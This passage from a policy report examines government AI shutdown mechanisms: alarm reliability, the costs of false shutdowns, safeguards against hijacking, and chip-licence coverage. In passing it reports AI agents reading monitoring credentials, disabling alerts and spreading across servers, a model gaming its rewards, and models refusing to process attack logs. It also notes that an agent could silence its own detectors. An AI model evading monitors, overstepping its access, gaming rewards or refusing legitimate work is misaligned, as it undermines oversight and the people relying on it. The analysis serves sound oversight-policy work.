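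A more basic limit for trigger design is that the database records harms and near harms, so it provides some evidence about missed alarms but none about how often people stop a harmless system. The 340 unused stops might persuade a legislator to make triggers more sensitive, but estimating the drawbacks of doing so requires a different calculation.

### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose that one week in 1,000 contains a real AI emergency. A detector catches 95 per cent of emergencies, and in an ordinary week it raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the detector should produce:

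real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms would be false, and a false alarm would occur about once every 100 weeks, or a little under two years. This would happen even with a fairly good detector, because emergencies are so rare in this example that a small error rate in ordinary weeks produces more false alarms than real ones.

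Nobody knows how rare they really are, and the answer depends heavily on that guess.

| Weeks with a real emergency | Alarms that are real, one detector | Alarms that are real, if two independent detectors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% |

Two officials who agree about how well the detector works could still disagree about whether to act on an alarm, because one thinks emergencies are a hundred times more common than the other does. False alarms also become more frequent as more detectors are used. If ten developers each had a detector with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each week, there would be a false alarm about every ten weeks.

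A weekly rate of 1 per cent is also hard to meet for a system that watches millions of events. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one session in 10,000, but a rule that allowed any single alert to trigger a cutoff would have shut the company down repeatedly.

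Automatic filters have already hindered the response to a real emergency. Tom's Hardware reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, two of Anthropic's models would not process the logs because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Requiring two detectors to raise the alarm before a cutoff would reduce false alarms. In the table's middle row, if the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same week in only 1 ordinary week in 10,000, or about once in 190 years. But they would both detect only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of real emergencies, so the share missed would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 10.

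| Rule | Emergencies caught | A false alarm about every | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 2 years | 9% |
| Either of two detectors is enough | 99.8% | 1 year | 5% |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 90% | 190 years | 90% |
| Both must agree, and 1 false alarm in 10 has a cause that fools both | 90% | 18 years | 45% |

The last row is probably closer to what a government could expect. If only a tenth of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, the share of alarms that are real falls by half.

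### When two checks share a fault

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US missile warning headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland falsely showed a massive Soviet nuclear attack. Launch crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. All three sites were displaying the same error, because test data had got into the live warning system, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. To an officer at any one site, the other two would have looked like confirmation. Officials recognised the error within three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, because data from the satellites and radars themselves showed no missiles.

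The following year a single 46-cent chip produced three false warnings in ten days. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to President Carter, dates them to 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The first alarm lasted six seconds and the second about half an hour. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the fault if it recurred, but the new software did not immediately catch it on 6 June.

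The base-rate calculation assumes that false alarms arrive at a steady rate, but these came in a cluster, as faults in one machine tend to do. Counting the November alarm, there were four in 30 weeks, or about 13 per cent of weeks if each had fallen in a different week. Earlier, on 3 October 1979, there was another, when a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile and senior officers held an emergency conference (National Security Archive, *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*). During one of the false alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to phone the president when he was told it was a mistake (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*).

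The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Ground radar then detected nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the satellite warning. The radar was a useful second check because sunlight on clouds could not set it off.

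For AI, most of the obvious second checks would be less independent. A government agency reviewing a developer's alarm will probably use the developer's logs, so an error in them would mislead both. In June the White House asked the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, which gave it a second opinion on the same evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute had run its own tests of Fable 5, so its result was closer to an independent check.

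Another difference from missile warning is that an AI agent may be able to tamper with the sensors monitoring it. During the July incident the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with such access might silence several detectors at once or trigger false alarms. The agent that disabled alerts in October apparently did so because it misread an instruction, but an agent trying to hide could disable them deliberately. A check outside the suspect system, such as the data centre's electricity meter or a report from the company under attack, is therefore worth more than another monitor inside it.

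A second check also takes time. The July agents got into their first Hugging Face server on 11 July and had spread across several groups of servers by 12 July, so a two-day review would have confirmed the emergency only after the worst had happened. This is a reason to respond to the first alarm with a small, easily reversed step, such as cutting one project's internet connection, and to keep the full shutdown for when a separate source confirms the alarm.

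### When people see the halt coming

A trigger can also change the behaviour it measures. Chinese stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell through both limits. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour of opening. After the pause, the loss reached 7 per cent within a minute or two, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

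The regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect". As the index approached a limit, some investors sold early for fear of being locked in, and their selling pushed it to the limit faster. The last fall on 7 January was fast even though the pause was supposed to calm people down, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Investors had other reasons to sell, since the Chinese currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to end.

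Setting the two limits so close together made a rush more likely. American exchanges pause trading when the main index falls by 7 per cent and again at 13, and close only at 20. In March 2020 the first limit paused trading on four days. The index did not reach the second limit on any of them, and the exchanges kept the system.

An AI developer that saw a cutoff coming would have similar reasons to hurry. It might speed up a training run to finish before the limit applied, or copy the model to a site the order would not cover. Regulators can reopen a stock market the next morning, but nobody can reliably undo a copy. Warning of an AI cutoff is therefore riskier in this respect than warning of a trading pause, unless the warning comes with a block on moving the model. Keeping the limit secret would prevent the rush, but then developers could not plan to stay below it.

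Developers and customers who know what a trigger covers can also avoid it. OpenAI already offers an automatic stop for customers' agents that seem to be misbehaving, and warns that the monitoring behind it "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". According to OpenAI, the system can block an agent only when the customer connects in ways that let it follow the whole conversation. With some other connections it can only send alerts, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces at all. A customer who wanted to keep a misbehaving agent running could choose that interface, although other safety checks would still apply there.

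## What would a mistaken or abusive shutdown do, and which safeguards limit the damage?

Any trigger sensitive enough to catch most real emergencies will sometimes stop a project that posed no danger. The harm from that mistake depends mostly on what the cutoff stops, since a finished service may have hundreds of millions of users and a training run has none yet.

### Pausing a training run

Chips often fail during long training runs, so developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint. After an unneeded shutdown, they can load the latest checkpoint and carry on, but they lose time and the use of expensive equipment.

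Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $36,000 each and last four years. The chips lose about $2.5 million in value each day, whether or not they are working. Buildings, staff and electricity contracts might bring the total to $5 million a day. A three-day pause would cost $15 million, and a 19-day pause, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, would cost $95 million. The developer may also fall behind its competitors, which is harder to estimate.

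A government can weigh this against the quality of its alarms. In the earlier example with one emergency in 1,000 weeks, only 9 per cent of a single detector's alarms were real. If a three-day pause would prevent the emergency whenever the alarm was real, pausing every time is worthwhile when:

average damage from an emergency > $15 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ $167 million

Most of the emergencies that worry governments would do far more damage than a short pause in training, so even a fairly unreliable alarm can justify one, as long as the pause really is short.

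### Stopping a service

Suppose the government instead stops a service that earns $20 million a day, and customers lose five dollars of output for every dollar they would have spent on it. A three-day stop would cost customers $300 million, and the emergency would have to threaten about $3.3 billion of damage to justify stopping on the same alarm. The factor of five is a guess. It could be far too high for customers who can switch to another model, or far too low for a hospital that can't.

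Short outages are already common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and a day at 17 model developers from January 2025 to mid-October 2026. That is about one a day, and they lasted under four hours on average. Wu also studied automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, where every new trading program leaves a public record. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new programs fell by a third. It was still down by a third two days later and rebounded on the third day.

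The trading programs already in use carried on as normal. They must act within milliseconds, and a cloud model takes seconds to answer, so they don't consult one while trading. Wu therefore shows that an outage delays people who use AI to build things, but a customer-service agent or a hospital tool that calls a model for every task would stop working.

The closest precedent for a government cutoff is Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, when the data protection regulator's order led OpenAI to block Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that for two business days Italian programmers were less likely to publish software, and then they recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, and only small losses on routine work such as debugging.

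These results probably understate what a similar ban would do now. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the ban was short, some programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have bypassed the ban. AI tools also did much less of a programmer's work in 2023 than they do in 2026.

Customers can protect themselves by arranging a second supplier, as TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends to businesses worried about a government shutdown. That would have worked in June, when only two models went offline. But ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use the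 site. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no confirmation that the three failures had a common cause. Still, an order to close a large data centre could take down several companies' services at once, possibly including a customer's backup supplier.

### What a worldwide failure looks like

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then, on Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many could not start up properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99 per cent of its customers' machines back online.

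Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

Cutting off an AI model should do less damage than the CrowdStrike outage, because a hospital's own computers would keep running. A fault in a chip licensing system would be more like that outage, since the same component would fail in many machines at once. If the fault were in the licensing office's servers, engineers could repair them and send out fresh licences. If it were in the circuits that check licences, owners would have to replace the chips. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing the kind of update that caused it in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few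 machines first. A licensing office should do the same with any change to its software.

### Could somebody hijack the switch?

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It notes that its processors are used in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says a shutdown could endanger lives wherever equipment has no proper backup.

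Attackers have targeted shutdown systems. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. AI agents can also obey shutdown orders from the wrong person. In another case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Perez would require proof that a stop order is genuine and that its sender has the right to give it, and would not let the agent control that check.

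How much harm a hijacker could do depends on the design. If chips obey an "off" command, anyone who steals the key that signs it can stop all of them at once. With expiring licences, a stolen signing key can keep forbidden chips running but can't stop anyone else's. To stop chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals, and the licensing office would have until the current licences ran out to respond. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft affects only one batch.

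Expiring licences carry their own risks. Petrie would add circuits that reset a chip's allowance when they detect voltage tampering, but an unstable power supply could presumably trigger them too. Buyers would also want proof that the licensing circuits don't leak data or alter results, so Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. The danger to scanners and radar is easier to avoid, since a government could limit the requirement to the large chips that data centres use for AI.

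Both NVIDIA and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for its own investigators. Only one commercial phone ever used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. Clipper is therefore a better warning about owners escaping a control than about hackers taking it over.

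On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), mentioned American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and said that American AI experts had revealed mature remote-shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA denied that anyone had remote access to its chips. The summons came about two weeks after the United States let H20 sales resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

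The regulator published no evidence of a switch, and China had its own commercial reasons to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. If suspicion alone can do that, chips with an openly advertised off-switch would be hard to sell in China unless it got something in return, such as a share in controlling the switch.

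### Could a government abuse it?

The United States has already used a security tool for trade purposes. In May 2025 the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to companies that make chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, restricting their sales to China. It withdrew them in early July, after a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare-earth exports. Lutnick later sent the same kind of letter to Anthropic. In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

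It is hard to prove that officials used a shutdown to punish a company they dislike. Critics suspected this in June 2026, but outsiders could not check because the government disclosed no specific finding. A dedicated shutdown law could make abuse easier to spot by permitting shutdowns only on listed safety grounds. Export controls openly serve foreign policy, so an official who uses them as a bargaining tool is not obviously breaking any rule.

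Perez proposes that every emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. The reasons take an hour or two to write, but an official in a hurry could give a one-line version immediately and the full version the next day.

### Could it provoke a rival, or drive work into hiding?

A government whose chips suddenly stop working may not know whether the cause is a safety measure, a trade sanction or the start of a war. The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 is a discouraging precedent. That July, Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, apparently intending to keep allowing some oil sales. Officials then released no money to pay for the oil, and exports stopped. Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States, attacked Pearl Harbor a little over four months later. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt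 intended, and Japan had other reasons for war. But a measure he seems to have meant as partial became total when officials carried it out, as Lutnick's order about foreigners did in 2026.

One safeguard is to explain the cutoff to the rival government, for instance over the planned hotline between Washington and Beijing. It is safer to call as the cutoff takes effect, with the evidence ready to show. This doesn't delay the cutoff, whereas a day's notice could let the targeted project copy its model elsewhere.

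Developers may also become less willing to report faults if a report could take a product offline for weeks. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed two of its own pauses only in August 2026. It had rolled back a model's training in February after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and had frozen some training environments in April. Nothing suggests that it was avoiding a shutdown, but outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies.

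California and Connecticut forbid AI companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger, and require the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. These rules help when an employee is willing to come forward, but they do less to stop a developer from rushing to finish a training run before the government hears of it. Officials should therefore be able to pause a run briefly on a credible tip.

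### Safeguards and the time they cost

| Safeguard | What it limits | Delay before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated steps | damage from a weak alarm | none for the first step, but a full stop comes later |
| Orderly shutdown | harm to systems that depend on the machine | minutes to hours |
| Several approvals | hijacking and political misuse | minutes to hours |
| Drills | mistakes and confusion | none, and they save time |
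| A stop that lapses unless confirmed | the length of a false alarm | none |
| Review after the stop | mistaken or abusive orders | none, if the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Compensation | the owner's losses, and the temptation to hide faults | none directly |
| Written restart conditions | the length of any stop | none |

Only the first three can delay a cutoff, and good preparation can shorten the delay.

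**Graduated steps.** Process plants have several layers of protection. An alarm gives the operator a chance to act, and an automatic shutdown follows if a reading crosses its limit. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if both fail. Car regulators have similar options. In 2023 the American road safety agency recalled two million Teslas over their driver-assistance feature, but the cars stayed on the road and received a software update with stricter driver monitoring.

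For AI, the first step could be as mild as blocking one kind of request or slowing a project's chips. OpenAI put similar limits on its own work in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's highest level of hacking risk. It moved the model to isolated test environments and paused internal work with it that did not meet tighter security rules, but development continued. Officials also need the power to skip steps, because an agent that is already spreading may do most of its damage while they wait to see whether a mild measure works.

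**Orderly shutdown.** Cutting the power to a chemical reactor without preparation can cause the explosion the operator was trying to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, in which the machine slows before losing power. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get off safely.

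An AI service could follow a similar order. The operator would first block outgoing connections so that the model can't be copied, then save its records, cancel agents' scheduled tasks and move essential customers to an older model. The first step takes minutes, and the rest can take an hour without giving a dangerous system much extra freedom.

Perez would make hospitals, banks and utilities responsible for maintaining a minimum service, such as sorting emergency patients, authorising payments or supplying water, when their AI tools fail. Regulators would also need a fallback so they don't depend on the system they may have to stop. These fallbacks are probably the most valuable safeguard for the public because they work just as well in an ordinary outage.

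People affected by a shutdown also need to know what is happening. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station. They saw little response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A company that shuts down a service should tell its customers at once what has stopped and when they will hear more.

**Requiring two officials to approve a shutdown** makes abuse harder and protects against a single stolen password, but it can be slow. If each official answers an emergency call within an hour 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both will answer within the hour only 64 per cent of the time. If any two of five officials can approve, the chance of getting two answers within the hour is over 99 per cent. The five should come from different institutions, because two officials who owe their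 jobs to the same minister are a weak check on that minister.

**Drills.** An operator could rehearse an AI shutdown by moving customers to a backup for an hour at a quiet time and recording how long the move took. This would cause some small disruptions, but the operator could choose when. Two escalator accidents near Boston suggest that preparation may speed up the response to an emergency. A man caught in an escalator in February 2026 died the following month, after a rescue that took more than twenty minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, somebody used the button within about two minutes, though one case doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

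Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. The US Clean Air Act contains a looser version, which lets the environmental regulator act without a court for up to sixty days. Under a 72-hour limit, Fable 5 would have returned on 15 June instead of 1 July, unless the government had justified a renewal.

A public service should come back automatically after 72 hours unless an official confirms the shutdown order, because every extra day hurts its customers. The danger is that a busy official forgets to confirm a justified stop. A suspect training run could stay off until someone approves a restart, since a few more days of delay would do relatively little harm.

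**Independent review.** A reviewer with access to the secret evidence could check an order within those 72 hours, while the stop stays in force. Review by ordinary courts is slower and may achieve less. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban in less than a month because the ban treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government replaced it with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that the government had not defied the first judgment by doing so. A shutdown law should therefore require new evidence for a second order against the same project.

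**Compensation.** Britain pays poultry farmers for healthy birds that officials kill during a bird flu outbreak, but not for birds that are already sick, which gives farmers a reason to report early. A similar rule for AI could compensate developers who promptly reported a problem that turned out to be harmless, and pay nothing to those who hid one. Compensation for the three-day training pause above would be about $15 million. Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if their own department had to pay, so the money should come from a central fund.

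**Restart conditions.** When American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, they let each aircraft fly again once its owner had modified the battery by an approved method. Both that order and the one for the 737 MAX required airlines to prove they had removed the danger, but neither set a date for the fleet's return or made it wait for the accident investigation to end.

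Perez wants AI orders to state what would end them and who may certify that the conditions are met. The June letter could have said that Fable 5 would return once a named laboratory had retested the safeguards and found that they blocked the reported jailbreak, and it could have given the laboratory five days to do the test. Because a false alarm may leave nothing to fix, an order should also end as soon as the reviewer finds that the evidence doesn't support it.

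## How much of the world's AI computing could these mechanisms reach, and by when?

Expiring licences and similar mechanisms built into chips can stop only the chips that have them, and so far almost none do. Their reach therefore depends on when chipmakers start including them and how quickly the new chips outnumber the old ones.

### How long the preparation takes

Turning a law into a working rule takes from a few months to well over a year. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 90 days for its first rules, and the Chip Security Act would allow a year for its first location requirement. Most of the SAFE AI draft would not take effect for 18 months. An understaffed agency could miss these deadlines.

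Changing the chips takes longer. Petrie's estimate of two to four years for a secure hardware licence is close to the 18 months to four years that Ansari cites. The estimate in Ansari then adds four years before enough chips in use have the feature. On that timeline, if chipmakers started in January 2027, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Because of delays like these, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that technical research cannot wait until governments want the tools.

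Firmware could be much faster, because chips already in use can receive an update. Petrie thought a licence check could be running on old and new chips within a year. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2025. They gave software controls on chips their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, and warned that owners might bypass software more easily than other controls. But they gave hardware-based location tracking the same rating, and NVIDIA now has software that does a rough version of that job, so these ratings can go out of date quickly. They gave their highest rating to simpler methods, such as tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres.

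### The share of computing covered

Suppose the world has an amount S of AI computing on the day when every new chip starts to carry the feature, and that the total grows by a factor g each year. After T years the total is S × g^T. If nobody has retired any old chips, they still account for S of it, so:

share covered = 1 − S ÷ (S × g^T) = 1 − g^(−T)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, earlier estimated that total capacity had multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate the feature would cover 70 per cent of capacity after one year and 91 per cent after two.

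Epoch AI's latest figure is lower, with the computing power added each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. This measures new chips, not the total, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* supports this with a November 2026 estimate that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

| Years after every new chip has the feature | Covered if g = 1.5 | Covered if g = 2.5 | Covered if g = 3.3 |
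|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 1 year | 33% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | 56% | 84% | 91% |
| 4 years | 80% | 97% | 99% |

The column for 1.5 is a guess at what a slowdown would do. Recent data show some signs of one, although Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Spending on AI equipment is also approaching $1 trillion a year, which will be hard to multiply many more times. A slowdown in AI investment would make the feature spread more slowly.

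The table also shows why people can disagree about how long deployment takes. At the current growth rate, two years of shipments would cover 84 per cent of capacity, which makes a further four years sound pessimistic. But the share rises only because new chips add to total capacity, while all the old chips remain.

### How much is left over

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on paper. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million. *Diversion and resale* (2026), also from Epoch AI, later treated 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, which implies 22 million. If the stock was around 20 million then and grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will be about 50 million at the end of this year.

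If every new chip had the feature from January 2027, which is much earlier than anyone expects, 84 per cent of capacity would have it two years later, but 50 million H100-equivalents would not. In the earlier metering example, 10,000 chips, or one five-thousandth of that remainder, could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

Chips made before the feature became standard will stay in use until they are retired. If they last four years, the last of them would be retired four years after the feature became standard, so the longer estimate is about right for a government that needs to reach nearly every chip. A government that mainly wants to stop the largest projects could do so much sooner, because a site big enough for them would be full of recent chips.

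At 2.5 times a year, capacity grows by about 8 per cent a month, so each month before the start date adds about that much to the stock without the feature. If development starts in January 2027 and takes at least 18 months, new hardware could ship in mid-2028 at the earliest. The stock without the feature would by then be close to 200 million H100-equivalents.

A firmware update would shrink this remainder directly. If a fraction f of the old capacity receives it on the first day, the formula becomes:

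share covered = 1 − (1 − f) × g^(−T)

With f at one half and g at 2.5, coverage would start at 50 per cent and reach 80 per cent after a year. But law-abiding owners would install the update first, and a project hiding from the government would avoid it.

These mechanisms would reach a different share of capacity if the worry is AI agents rather than training. Newer chips are much better at running agents, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, mechanisms applied to one year of new shipments would cover 78 per cent of that capacity. The old chips could still run a copied model, but less efficiently.

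### What an ordinary order can already reach

Officials don't need a chip feature to shut down chips whose owners obey the law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An American shutdown power that bound those five companies would cover as much capacity on its first day as a chip feature would after 16 months of shipments. Some of their data centres are abroad, where another government might object to a shutdown.

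An expiring licence is most useful for the other 29 per cent, but it would be hardest to introduce there, because that share includes the Chinese-made and smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act would reach far less, because it applies only to exports. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent elsewhere. If those proportions held, location checks on new exports would cover about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing after a year.

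### Chinese chips

The 10 per cent for China includes the chips it makes itself. According to Epoch AI, Huawei now supplies China with more AI computing power than NVIDIA does, judged by the chips' paper specifications, because American controls on the H20 interrupted NVIDIA's official sales there. In early 2024 Huawei was making about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, while NVIDIA sold more than 550,000 in H100 and H200 chips alone. Huawei's output has presumably grown since, but so has that of other suppliers. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

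IFP argues that Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Consistent with this, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The record for the largest AI data centre stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has since doubled every seven months. If Colossus 2 is on that trend, it has about 1.3 million, and Horinger, at seven per cent of that, has about 90,000. That is nine times the 10,000 chips in the metering example. A country with only a tenth of the world's computing would be at a serious disadvantage in AI, but it would still have far more than one dangerous project needs.

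Huawei's chips would come under a cutoff only through China's own government or a shared-key agreement that China had joined.

Chinese customers also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. These chips are easier to reach, because the company renting them out can end a customer's access. But it is hard to know who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which cloud companies check their clients' identities, to see how people get round its existing rules.

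### Stockpiled and smuggled chips

Buyers who expect a rule have a reason to order early, but demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, so they could not simply buy several years' worth. Factory output limits how many chips without the feature can exist when the rule takes effect, and stockpiling mostly changes who owns them. This could still be a problem if the buyers most eager to avoid a licence outbid the rest.

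Legislators could reduce the incentive to hoard by applying the rule to chips made after a certain date, regardless of when they are sold. A long gap between signature and enforcement increases that incentive. If a licence rule took a year to come into force, as the Chip Security Act's first requirement would, the stock of chips without the feature would grow 2.5 times even if nobody hoarded.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing there. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined an estimate of about 530,000, based on indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with one of about 700,000, based on reports about the Chinese black market.

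The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's model assumes a share between 10 and 80 per cent. The reported cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though many are allegations untested in court, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

Together, the smuggled chips could complete a 10²⁵-operation training run in under 11 hours, but they almost certainly aren't all used together, because many were sold in small lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is too few to train a leading model but enough to run a copied one.

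Expiring licences would deter future smuggling but do nothing about the chips that smugglers have already moved.

### Models that anyone can download

Even complete coverage of new chips would leave out published models, whose weights anyone can copy and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best published models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be freely available about four months later, unless developers withhold it.

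A cutoff aimed at one company's model is therefore useful only for a limited time. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 fell well within those four months. A six-month suspension would probably outlast its usefulness, unless the government also persuaded other developers, including Chinese ones, not to publish anything comparable.

Barnett and colleagues say that stopping people from using a model becomes very hard once its weights are public. They list monitoring or restricting consumer computers as one response, and rate it among the least ready of the measures they examined. They hope governments will not need to do this, but say it may be necessary if dangerous models have already spread.

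### How far AI moves during the delay

In the earlier worked examples, a pre-authorized order stopped the known chips on day 7 and weekly licences stopped the rest by day 13. Whether that is fast enough depends partly on how much AI changes in the meantime.

The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it had been doubling every 89 days since 2024.

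In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the earlier trend was a doubling every four months and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

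The table shows how much the time horizon would grow during three response times under each of these rates. The last column gives the computing that a project with 100,000 chips could do, at the speed used in the metering example.

| Response time | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Training runs of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 2 weeks | 12% | 8% | 5% | 4.8 |
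| 3 months | about 100% | 68% | 35% | about 30 |

**Two days** is too short for AI in general to change much, and a stop that quick would interrupt almost any leading training run before it finished. It may still be too slow to contain an escape or a theft. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July spread from one server to several groups of servers within about a day, and a thief with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours.

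Weekly licences need roughly **two weeks** to stop every chip. Models would improve slightly in that time, but testers could hardly tell, since METR says measuring a single model usually takes at least one to two weeks. The more practical dangers are that somebody who had copied a model would have time to find the few chips needed to run it, and that a project with 100,000 chips could finish several training runs that each reached the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

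On the four-month trend, a three-month delay would be long enough for the time horizon to grow by two-thirds and for openly downloadable models to get three-quarters of the way to matching the model that caused the alarm. A delay this long happened in the Medicare case, where 92 days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator had both heard about the breach.

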